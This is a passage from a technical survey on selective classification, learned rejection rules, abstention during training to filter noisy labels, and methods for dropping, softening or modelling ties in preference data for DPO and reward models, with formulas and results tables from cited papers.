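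When the supervisor's labels may be wrong, we can't assume that some classifier in the set fits every label, since one wrong label can rule out the perfect classifier. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv drop this assumption and aim only to match the best classifier in the set on the cases where their classifier doesn't abstain. Their exact method takes too much computation to be practical, but their approximation consistently outperformed abstaining on the cases closest to the decision boundary.

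### A threshold with a guarantee

For neural networks, Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained classifier and any confidence score, and search for a threshold on that score. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), needs $m$ cases with trusted labels, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small acceptable probability $\delta$ of missing the target.

1. Sort the trusted cases by confidence and take the middle one's confidence as a trial threshold.
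2. Count the cases above the threshold, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Find the highest true error rate $b$ that is still plausible given that count, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ times, halving the range each time.

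Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps corrects for testing several thresholds on the same data. The bound is conservative when a threshold keeps few cases. With 5,000 trusted cases and $\delta = 0.001$, if a threshold keeps 500 cases with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1.9%.

Lowering the target error rate reduces coverage, the share of cases kept, by an amount that depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a 20% target kept 78% of the test images, with an observed error rate of 18.1%. A 2% target kept only 21%, with an observed error rate of 1.9%. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, but a poor score reduces coverage. The guarantee applies only to the average error over cases drawn from the same population as the trusted ones. In reinforcement learning, the same kind of certificate can determine which policy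 updates to keep.

### Learning the rejection rule

Everything so far takes the classifier and its confidence as given. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, train two functions together: a predictor $h$, whose sign gives the label $y = \pm 1$, and a rejector $r$, which refuses a case when $r(x) \le 0$. The loss charges 1 for an error on a kept case and $c$ for a refusal:

$$L = \mathbf{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\;\mathbf{1}[r(x) \le 0].$$

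Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, calls this merged abstention, and calls a filter on top of a finished classifier attached abstention. A confidence threshold $\gamma$ is the special case $r(x) = |h(x)| - \gamma$. A threshold is enough for the best possible predictor, because an input's distance from the boundary then determines the probability of error, but it can fail for real predictors, which come from a limited family.

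Cortes and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional drawing. To put numbers on it, suppose cases are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 4, each label is equally likely to be positive or negative. From 4 to 6 the labels are all negative, and above 6 they are all positive. The best single cut is at 6. With $c = 0.25$, a developer should reject everything below 4, for an average loss of 0.10.

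With the cut at 6, a confidence threshold cannot reject only the cases below 4, where the labels are random. It treats a case at 1, five units from the cut, as much safer than a case at 7, one unit away, so it would reject the clean cases around 6 before the random ones. The best choice with this cut is to reject nothing and accept a loss of 0.20. Moving the cut to 3 and rejecting everything within three units of it lowers the loss to 0.15, but discards the clean cases between 4 and 6. A separate rejector can learn to reject the cases below 4 wherever the predictor puts its boundary. In training data, the region below 4 could be one careless annotator's work or one topic that the supervisor doesn't understand.

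Because the loss counts errors, it gives gradient methods no slope to follow. Cortes and colleagues minimise a convex upper bound on it instead,

$$L_{MH} = \max\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\; c\Big(1 - \tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\; 0\Big).$$

The first term grows when the rule keeps a case that the predictor gets wrong, and the second grows when the rule rejects a case. The constants are chosen so that the minimum agrees with Chow's rule when data is unlimited and $h$ and $r$ are unrestricted.

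They compared this method with the standard confidence-based algorithm on seven small datasets. The table shows the results for five of them, with $c = 0.25$. For the last two columns, they adjusted the confidence threshold so that both methods rejected the same share of cases.

| Dataset | Average cost, threshold | Average cost, learned | Rejected by learned rule | Error on kept cases, threshold | Error on kept cases, learned |
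|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 5.2% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 43.9% | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 70.0% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 98.0% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

The learned rule had a significantly lower cost on five of the seven datasets. On the liver data it did slightly worse. Its error rate there was 0.3%, but it rejected 98% of the cases, so its cost was almost the same as that of rejecting everything. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from a better predictor, since the two methods trained different ones.

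*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains more generally why abstaining below a confidence threshold falls short of the ideal. If a classifier is right on 80% of cases, a perfect ordering would rank all the correct cases first. The classifier could then answer 80% of cases without error, or 90% with 89% accuracy. Real classifiers do worse for five reasons: some cases are unpredictable, the model is too limited, the confidence score orders cases badly, the evaluation data are finite, and either the data shift or training does not reach its optimum.

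Calibration, the usual remedy for poor confidence scores, does little to improve how they rank cases. Temperature scaling, for example, makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme but rarely changes which of two cases ranks higher, so at a fixed coverage the filter keeps nearly the same cases. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that draw on more features of each case improved the ranking much. Calibration still matters for a developer who uses a fixed threshold such as $h/(g+h)$, because it affects how many cases pass.

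### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, applied the idea to training itself. Their deep abstaining classifier can decline to learn from a case while training is under way. It is an image classifier with one extra output. Besides a probability for each of the $k$ classes, the network gives a probability $p_a$ to abstaining. If $p_j$ is the probability of the class on the label, the loss is

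$$L = (1-p_a)\left(-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_a}\right) + \alpha\log\frac{1}{1-p_a}.$$

The fraction $p_j/(1-p_a)$ is the label's share of the probability not assigned to abstention. Its negative logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which the factor $1-p_a$ shrinks. The last term penalizes abstention, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. When $p_a = 0$, the formula reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. The network never abstains if $\alpha$ is very large, and it can abstain on everything with almost no penalty if $\alpha$ is near zero.

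In between, a training step increases abstention on a case when

$$\alpha < (1-p_a)\left(-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_a}\right).$$

Suppose the network gives 20% to abstaining and 10% to the labelled class. The label's share of the remaining probability is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 2.08. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a threshold of about 1.66. The next training step moves more probability to abstaining if $\alpha$ is below the threshold, such as 1, and moves some back if $\alpha$ is above it, such as 2. If the network had given the labelled class 60% instead, the threshold would have been 0.23, and the probability of abstaining would fall for both values of $\alpha$.

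For a network that is not yet abstaining, the condition reduces to $p_j < e^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the network begins to abstain when it assigns the labeled class a probability below about 37%. This resembles Chow's rule, but the threshold applies to the probability of the labeled class rather than that of the most probable class. The network therefore also moves toward abstaining when it is confident that the label is wrong.

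$\alpha$ is hard to choose because the losses shrink as the network learns. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained without abstention for the first 20 epochs (passes through the data) and kept a running average of the right-hand side of the condition. They then set $\alpha$ to 1/64 of that average, so that the network abstained on all but the easiest images, and raised it in equal steps over the remaining epochs. The network keeps learning the labelled class even while it abstains, because the gradient for that class never changes sign. As it learned, it abstained on fewer images.

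#### Smudges and monkeys

To see what the network would abstain on, Thulasidasan and colleagues took 5,000 training photographs in ten classes, smudged 10% of them and gave the smudged images random labels. An ordinary network classified more than 82% of the test images correctly after training on the clean data, but less than 75% after training on the altered data. The abstaining network's abstention rate settled at about 10% of the training images between epochs 120 and 150. At its best epoch, it abstained on nearly all the smudged test images and almost nothing else. An ordinary network trained without the training images it had abstained on was much more accurate than one trained on the full altered set.

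The next experiment used a whole class instead of a smudge. Every monkey image in the training set received a random label, and the network then abstained on about 80% of the monkey images in the test set. An ordinary network classified about 20% of those test images correctly. Many of its answers had at least 90% confidence, and most of these were wrong, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them. Even so, the abstaining network had a small but consistent advantage over confidence thresholds.

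In a third experiment, the researchers blurred 20% of the images and randomised their labels. The abstaining network was right on about 79% of the images it chose to classify, while the ordinary network was right on 63% of all the images. Much of that gap exists because the two figures cover different sets of images. The ordinary network did no better than chance on the blurred images, which implies it was right on about 76% of the sharp ones.

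About a tenth of the monkey images kept the right label by chance, but the network learned to abstain on monkey images in general rather than just the mislabeled ones. The researchers had removed the smudged images and retrained, but they didn't do the same with the monkeys because that would have eliminated the class. Similarly, if a supervisor is unreliable about one subject, a model could learn to abstain on the whole subject and lose the supervisor's correct judgements along with the wrong ones.

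#### Sliding into memorising

The abstention in the smudge experiment did not last, and the network began to memorise the random labels after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 160. Memorising a label raises $p_j$ and lowers the loss. By the condition above, once the loss falls below the penalty, every further step reduces abstention. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that with a fixed $\alpha$ and enough training, the network ends up abstaining on either everything or nothing. Their tuning schedule prevents the first outcome but not the second, so the developer has to stop training in time. Thulasidasan and colleagues chose the stopping point with a validation set whose labels they assumed to be clean, so the method depends on some trusted labels.

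#### A high loss can mean a hard case

The method uses the learner's own loss in place of any measure of the supervisor's uncertainty, so the threshold of 1.66 in the example above applies equally to a hard image and a mislabelled one.

The experiments with arbitrary errors give some idea of how much this hurts performance. Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised a share of the labels in standard image collections and trained the abstaining network. They then removed every image whose label the network still predicted wrongly at its best epoch, and trained an ordinary network on the rest. The table compares this method with training on everything and with removing exactly the corrupted labels.

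| Dataset and share of random labels | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, after cleaning | Accuracy, only bad labels removed | Share removed by cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 77% |

Cleaning beat training on everything in each case, even though the correct label was always the most frequent one. This is evidence that the $2p-1$ argument is incomplete for large networks, which can memorise wrong labels before they cancel out. In the last row, however, the filter removed 77% of the images when only 60% had random labels, so it must have discarded more than two fifths of the images with untouched labels. About 97% of the remaining labels were correct, yet accuracy was 12 points lower than with perfect cleaning,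 so the loss of correct labels probably explains most of the difference.

Losses are also hard to compare across classes. Suppose annotators label one kind of animal correctly 40% of the time and spread their errors over many labels, but give 45% of the images of another kind the same wrong label. A network that has learned these frequencies has a loss of 0.92 on a correct label of the first kind and 0.80 on that wrong label of the second, so a filter that removes high-loss cases would drop the correct label first. Gui and colleagues prove that loss separates right labels from wrong ones among cases with the same label, provided that errors depend only on the true class and no class has too many errors. They recommend ranking cases within each class by their average loss over all of training. Without such a correction, selecting cases by loss can discard rare classes.

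Consistent labeling mistakes cause the opposite problem, since the network can learn them and then has a low loss on them. In another test, Thulasidasan and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to the next class in its group. Cleaning led to 65.3% accuracy. A method that corrects the loss for the pattern of errors, without dropping any examples, reached 70.8% when it was given the pattern but only 34.4% when it had to estimate it.

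More troublingly, the cleaning step can make contested cases look unanimous. Suppose the five votes on rent control, three for A and two for B, enter the data separately. A network that learns the split correctly will predict A, which doesn't match the two votes for B. Cleaning removes those two votes, so the next model trains only on the three for A.

### Since 2019

Later work has mostly strengthened the theory. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes two lines of this work. In the one Mozannar and Sontag began in 2020, the classifier has an extra output for rejection, as the deep abstaining classifier does, but the loss includes an explicit penalty for rejecting. They proved that minimising this loss produces the best possible rule, given enough data and an unrestricted model. Later researchers found that with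 a restricted model, minimising the loss can fail to find a perfect solution when one exists.

The other line of work builds on the separate rejector of Cortes and colleagues, whose guarantees covered only two classes. Mao solves the open problem of extending them to many classes by introducing new loss functions. Some of these let a developer first train a predictor in the ordinary way and then train the rejector. Mao also treats abstention as a special case of deferral, in which the learner chooses among several experts with different costs. Other methods from 2019 and 2020, including SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, change the network or its loss so that the network learns prediction and rejection together.

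Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, apply selective classification to training data. They let a model label a large dataset and keep only a subset in which the expected share of wrong labels stays below a target $\alpha$ (unrelated to the penalty above). Their method, Conformal Labeling, first runs the model on a small calibration set with trusted labels and collects the uncertainty scores of the labels it got wrong. Each new label then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those errors with an uncertainty score as low as its own or lower. A small p-value means that wrong labels seldom have such low uncertainty.

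The method chooses the loosest cut-off whose estimated error rate meets the target. For example, if 20% of 10,000 new labels are wrong, accepting every label with a p-value up to 0.3 should let through about 30% of those 2,000 errors, or 600. If at least 6,000 labels pass in total, about 10% of them or less are wrong.

With a target error rate of 10% on ImageNet, the filter kept 64.6% of the labels from a classifier that was wrong on 26.7% of the images, and 9.8% of the kept labels were wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method kept 58.0%, with 7.5% wrong, but it controls a slightly different error rate. With the same target on a set of medical exam questions, the filter kept 38.3% of the labels from a language model that was wrong a third of the time. To meet the target, it discarded almost half of the model's correct answers.

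Huang and colleagues also tested whether the kept labels make useful training data. They trained three kinds of classifier on 2,000 synthetic cases in ten classes, used each classifier to label another 18,000 cases, and retrained it with the labels that passed a 10% target.

| Classifier | Labels kept | Wrong among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6,142 | 9.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
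| Neural network | 5,715 | 8.9% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Boosted trees | 4,006 | 9.6% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

The filtered labels helped, but the experiment does not show that the filtering itself helped. It did not include a classifier trained on all 18,000 labels. Each of the original classifiers was right about 60% to 66% of the time, so the $2p-1$ argument gives some reason to think that the discarded labels were useful too. The experiment also did not include a classifier that added the 2,000 trusted calibration cases to its training data, which would have doubled the number of correct labels it started with.

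The guarantee also weakens when a developer filters and retrains repeatedly, as many training pipelines do. In one such test on handwritten digits, 5.6% of the accepted labels were wrong against a target of 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the later rounds no longer resembled the calibration data, and note that keeping the error rate below the target in each round does not guarantee that it stays below the target across all rounds. Their guarantee, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, applies to the average error rate over the whole dataset. They offer a version that controls the error rate within each group, but the developer must define the groups in advance and have trusted labels for each.

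## Dropping, softening or keeping uncertain preference labels

The filters described so far mostly remove class labels, which a trusted judge can mark right or wrong. Many preference pairs have no correct answer, but developers often filter them the same way, training only on pairs with a clear winner. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

### Direct preference optimisation

Most of their experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without first training a reward model. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before preference training. An answer's score depends on how much more likely training has made it:

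$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on their margin $d$:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

As with a reward model, the push on the margin, $\sigma(-d)$, shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead but never reaches zero.

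This loss requires a winner and a loser in each pair, so developers tend to choose pairs with a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Llama 3's developers kept pairs in which one answer was labelled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar answers. Qwen2's developers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the two that their reward model scored highest and lowest.

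### Three experiments on difficult pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that difficult pairs can harm a model even when their labels are correct. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest average losses.

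They tested it on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs that language models rated. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All pairs, with every label softened to 60% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
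| All pairs, with labels flipped where a reward model disagreed | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after scoring earlier runs on the same 805 prompts, which may have inflated the result. But win rates also rose on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral.

To test whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This did not help, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. The test only rules out that most of these labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping all of them would correct that quarter and spoil the other three quarters. The test also does not rule out that some pairs are contested, with neither label being wrong.

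Their own explanation is that difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. Across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A pair that harms a small model may therefore help a larger one, which is a reason to keep it in the dataset.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They used a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences to calculate $d$ for every pair in four datasets, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They reason that these pairs give the strongest training signal because $\sigma(-d)$ grows as $d$ shrinks.

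A strong signal can still be in the wrong direction. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed value of the gap, so a pair with a gap of −3, where the selecting model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one, comes ahead of a pair with a gap of 0. If more than 10% of the pairs have negative gaps, the selected tenth will contain only such pairs. Their theoretical argument covers only gaps of zero or more, and they call negative gaps undesirable.

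The two methods also use nearly the same formula. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by $-\log\sigma(d)$, which is highest where $d$ is lowest, so they discard the low-$d$ pairs that Qi and colleagues keep. The two groups calculate $d$ with different models. Gao and colleagues start from the model they are about to train, whereas Qi and colleagues use a separate model and then train a different one on the selected pairs.

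Qi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a tenth of the data, again using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% chosen by Gao and colleagues' method | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.9% |

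Choosing the smallest gaps gained only about one percentage point over choosing at random. A random tenth of the data did nearly as well as the full set, or better, so the experiment mainly shows that much of the data was redundant. It is also a harsh test of Selective DPO, because Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs.

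Small subsets did more harm when Qi and colleagues used them to train reward models. On Skywork, training on only the pairs with the smallest gaps, instead of all the pairs, raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 69% to 78% but cut accuracy on reasoning from 84% to 61%. A model trained on a random tenth of the pairs scored 63% on reasoning, so most of that loss came from having less data.

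Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, keep the difficult pairs, meaning those with a small gap between the two answers' ratings, but change the loss. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below 1 point, so a strict filter would discard much of the data. They agree that DPO handles these pairs badly. When they trained models on 5,000 pairs each, the models trained on wide-gap pairs did better than those trained on narrow-gap pairs.

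They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred answer less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so training can lower both. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops by 90%, the loss still falls. The risk seems greatest when the answers are very similar.

Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps. It then uses ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the roughly 7,400 narrowest pairs, which directly raises the probability of those answers. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 16.6% of comparisons compared with 20.4%. The method was sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues moved about half of the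 dataset to ordinary fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the starting model's rate.

They also compared MixDPO with a version that stopped before the narrow pairs. Fine-tuning on those pairs clearly improved the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, which suggests that much of the benefit came from shorter answers.

Answer length may also explain part of the gain from dropping pairs. Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO on Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback with a newer judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, although they still found a gain with their own judge after correcting for length.

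### What "difficult" means

A developer might call each of these three pairs difficult. The first has two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one slightly clearer than the other. The second has two long proofs, one with an error that only an expert would notice. The third is the rent-control pair, on which annotators voted three to two.

A small rating gap would identify the explanations, because they are close in quality. The proofs could have very different ratings if an expert had checked them, but a small model would probably have a high loss on them because it can't find the error. Only the votes would show the doubt about rent control. Averaged ratings could give that pair a wide or narrow gap, depending on how strongly each annotator felt.

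The papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they deal with different kinds of pairs. Pang and colleagues study pairs that are close in quality, Gao and colleagues study pairs that are hard for the learner, and Qi and colleagues select pairs that a second model scores as close or flags as probably mislabelled. None of these papers measures whether people disagree, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from language models. Zhang and colleagues found that a small reward margin is a poor way to identify pairs that people disagree about. A higher win rate on general prompts is also weak evidence of how a model answers disputed questions.

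### Ties as a third label

An annotator who finds two answers equally good has told the developer something, and a third label can record it. Statisticians worked out two ways of adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

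and leaves the remaining probability for a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to depend only on their scores, as in the original model. That leads to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, P(A \succ B),$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues choose $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equal answers tie half the time. The models then give these probabilities:

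| Margin | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 50% | none | 50% |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper or Davidson | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | Bradley–Terry | 88% | none | 12% |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

Chen and colleagues built one version of DPO on the Rao–Kupper model and another on the Davidson model. In both, a tie pulls the margin toward zero. At a margin of 2, the downward pull is 0.67 under Rao–Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. If the same pair were labeled a win for A, ordinary DPO would give an upward push of 0.12. A 50/50 target in the ordinary loss would give a downward pull of 0.38, so the treatment of ties in Christiano and colleagues' early experiments had a similar effect.

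To test these losses, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly better one counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The same happened with French sentences and with summaries of Reddit posts. This supports the common practice of dropping ties when the only alternative is to train on them as wins.

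With the tie-aware losses, the damage disappeared and quality matched that of DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, while the models stayed closer to the reference model. Training on ties did not raise the models' best quality, but it greatly changed the preference probabilities they assigned to new tied pairs. DPO trained only on clear pairs gave most of these pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, its margins on them averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with a standard deviation of 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version.

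This is unusually direct evidence about pairs that training leaves out. With no label to show which of two nearly equal translations was better, the model still acquired a strong preference, sometimes for one and sometimes for the other. The Rao–Kupper version recognised 72% of the tied pairs, up from 33%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. These ties came from an automatic score, so the experiment does not show how either model would treat questions that divide people.

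Tie models are also useful outside DPO. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), moral arguments compete in a tournament where some contests end in ties, and the Rao–Kupper model turns the results into rewards for reinforcement learning.

### What happens when annotators must choose

Many annotation tasks offer no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what this does to a reward model. They assume that people's real judgements follow the Rao–Kupper model, and that anyone who sees a tie but has to choose picks at random. The share of people who choose A is then the share who really prefer it plus half of those who see a tie. If $d^*$ is the true margin and $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data learns the margin

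$$\hat d = d^* + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d^*}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d^*}}.$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d^*$, so the learned preference is too weak, and more data does not correct this. With $\theta = 3$ and a true margin of 2, 71% of people prefer A and 25% see a tie. When those who see a tie must choose, the share picking A rises to 83%, and the learned margin is 1.61. Small margins shrink by about a quarter when $\theta = 3$ and by 44% when $\theta = 5$.

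The model still predicts the forced choices correctly. The mistake is to read its margin as the strength of people's preferences. If the tie threshold is the same everywhere, the order of the margins does not change, so a filter that drops the 20% of pairs with the smallest margins would still drop the same pairs. A filter with a fixed cut-off would drop more pairs.

Liu and colleagues subtract the distortion during training. This raised a very small language model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56% or 54% of the decided comparisons, depending on the judge. They had no human data with ties, so they asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 pairs. The number of ties depended heavily on which model judged the pairs, as one found 847 and the other 3,553.

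The assumption that undecided annotators choose at random is important. If they tend to pick the longer answer, their choices do not cancel out, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

A tie label also misrepresents a pair of answers that annotators disagree about. Five people who find two answers equally good may produce a similar average to five who split three to two with strong feelings, but only the first group would be content with either answer.

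### Soft labels

A soft label can record the split itself. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer answer A. If the model gives A a probability $q$ of being preferred, the loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1 - q).$$

At $q = 0.95$, this comes to $0.7 \times 0.051 + 0.3 \times 2.996 = 0.935$. The table compares the result with the loss for a majority label.

| Model's probability for A | Loss, majority label | Loss, 70/30 label | Push on the margin, 70/30 label |
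|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | +0.20 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.935 | −0.25 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.389 | −0.29 |

The 70/30 loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the model predicts 70%. It can't reach zero because no single prediction can match both the seven votes and the three. The amount above 0.611 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators'. When the model predicts 95%, the divergence is 0.32.

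A model trained with DPO may almost never write answer B, even if it correctly predicts that 30% of people prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of writing A rather than B, so training multiplies those odds by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, as a formula in Chen and colleagues' paper implies. This factor is 2.3 when $\beta = 1$ and about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

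Developers often have only one label per pair, so they can't calculate a split. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes two versions of DPO for this situation: cDPO trains every pair toward the same level of confidence, and rDPO corrects the loss using an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Both apply a single figure to the whole dataset, so they treat a unanimous pair and the rent-control pair the same. That may be why softening every label to 60% did so little in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

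The evidence for labels that differ from case to case comes mainly from classification. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either majority labels or the full distribution of annotators' labels. They argue that when people legitimately disagree, this distribution is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one right answer.

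| Task | Annotators per item | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| How two sentences relate | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that matches only the result for the photographs. The other two tasks had reductions of 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. On the sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3%, and the classifier's uncertainty followed the annotators' more closely, though the correlation was still only 0.28. Accuracy did not change significantly on the other tasks.

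Collecting several votes per item can change the majority label as well as soften it, so some of the accuracy gains that earlier researchers credited to soft labels may come from the changed labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They collected about six new judgements for each image in samples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a set of ambiguous digits that one model had generated and another had labelled. The new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones.

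They then trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table shows the range of accuracy gains across the networks at each step, in percentage points.

| Test images | From original to new majority label | From new majority to soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agree | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagree | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
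| Generated, annotators agree | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Generated, annotators disagree | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On generated digits that people found clear, most of the gain came from correcting the labels rather than softening them. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made the whole gain look like an effect of softening. On disputed generated digits, correction helped much less. Softening helped about as much as it did on the clear digits, so it accounted for at least half of the gain. Soft labels had their largest effect on calibration. For the strongest network on disputed handwritten digits, KL divergence was 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels.

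Labels from a model were a poor substitute for human ones. The generated digits originally came with soft labels from a classifier. In one network trained on these labels, confidence correlated at only −0.10 with the share of annotators who felt unsure, compared with −0.72 after training on human soft labels. A developer who softens preference labels with a reward model's probabilities may therefore train a model to be uncertain about the wrong cases. However, Pavlovic and colleagues tested only one method of generating labels, and other methods might work better.

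Neither study included a model trained without the disputed items, so neither shows that softening beats dropping. The results also may not apply to preferences. Training on every vote did not help Zhang and colleagues' reward models recognise disputed pairs, and disagreements about a blurred digit are simpler than disagreements about rent control.

### Choices with no preference behind them

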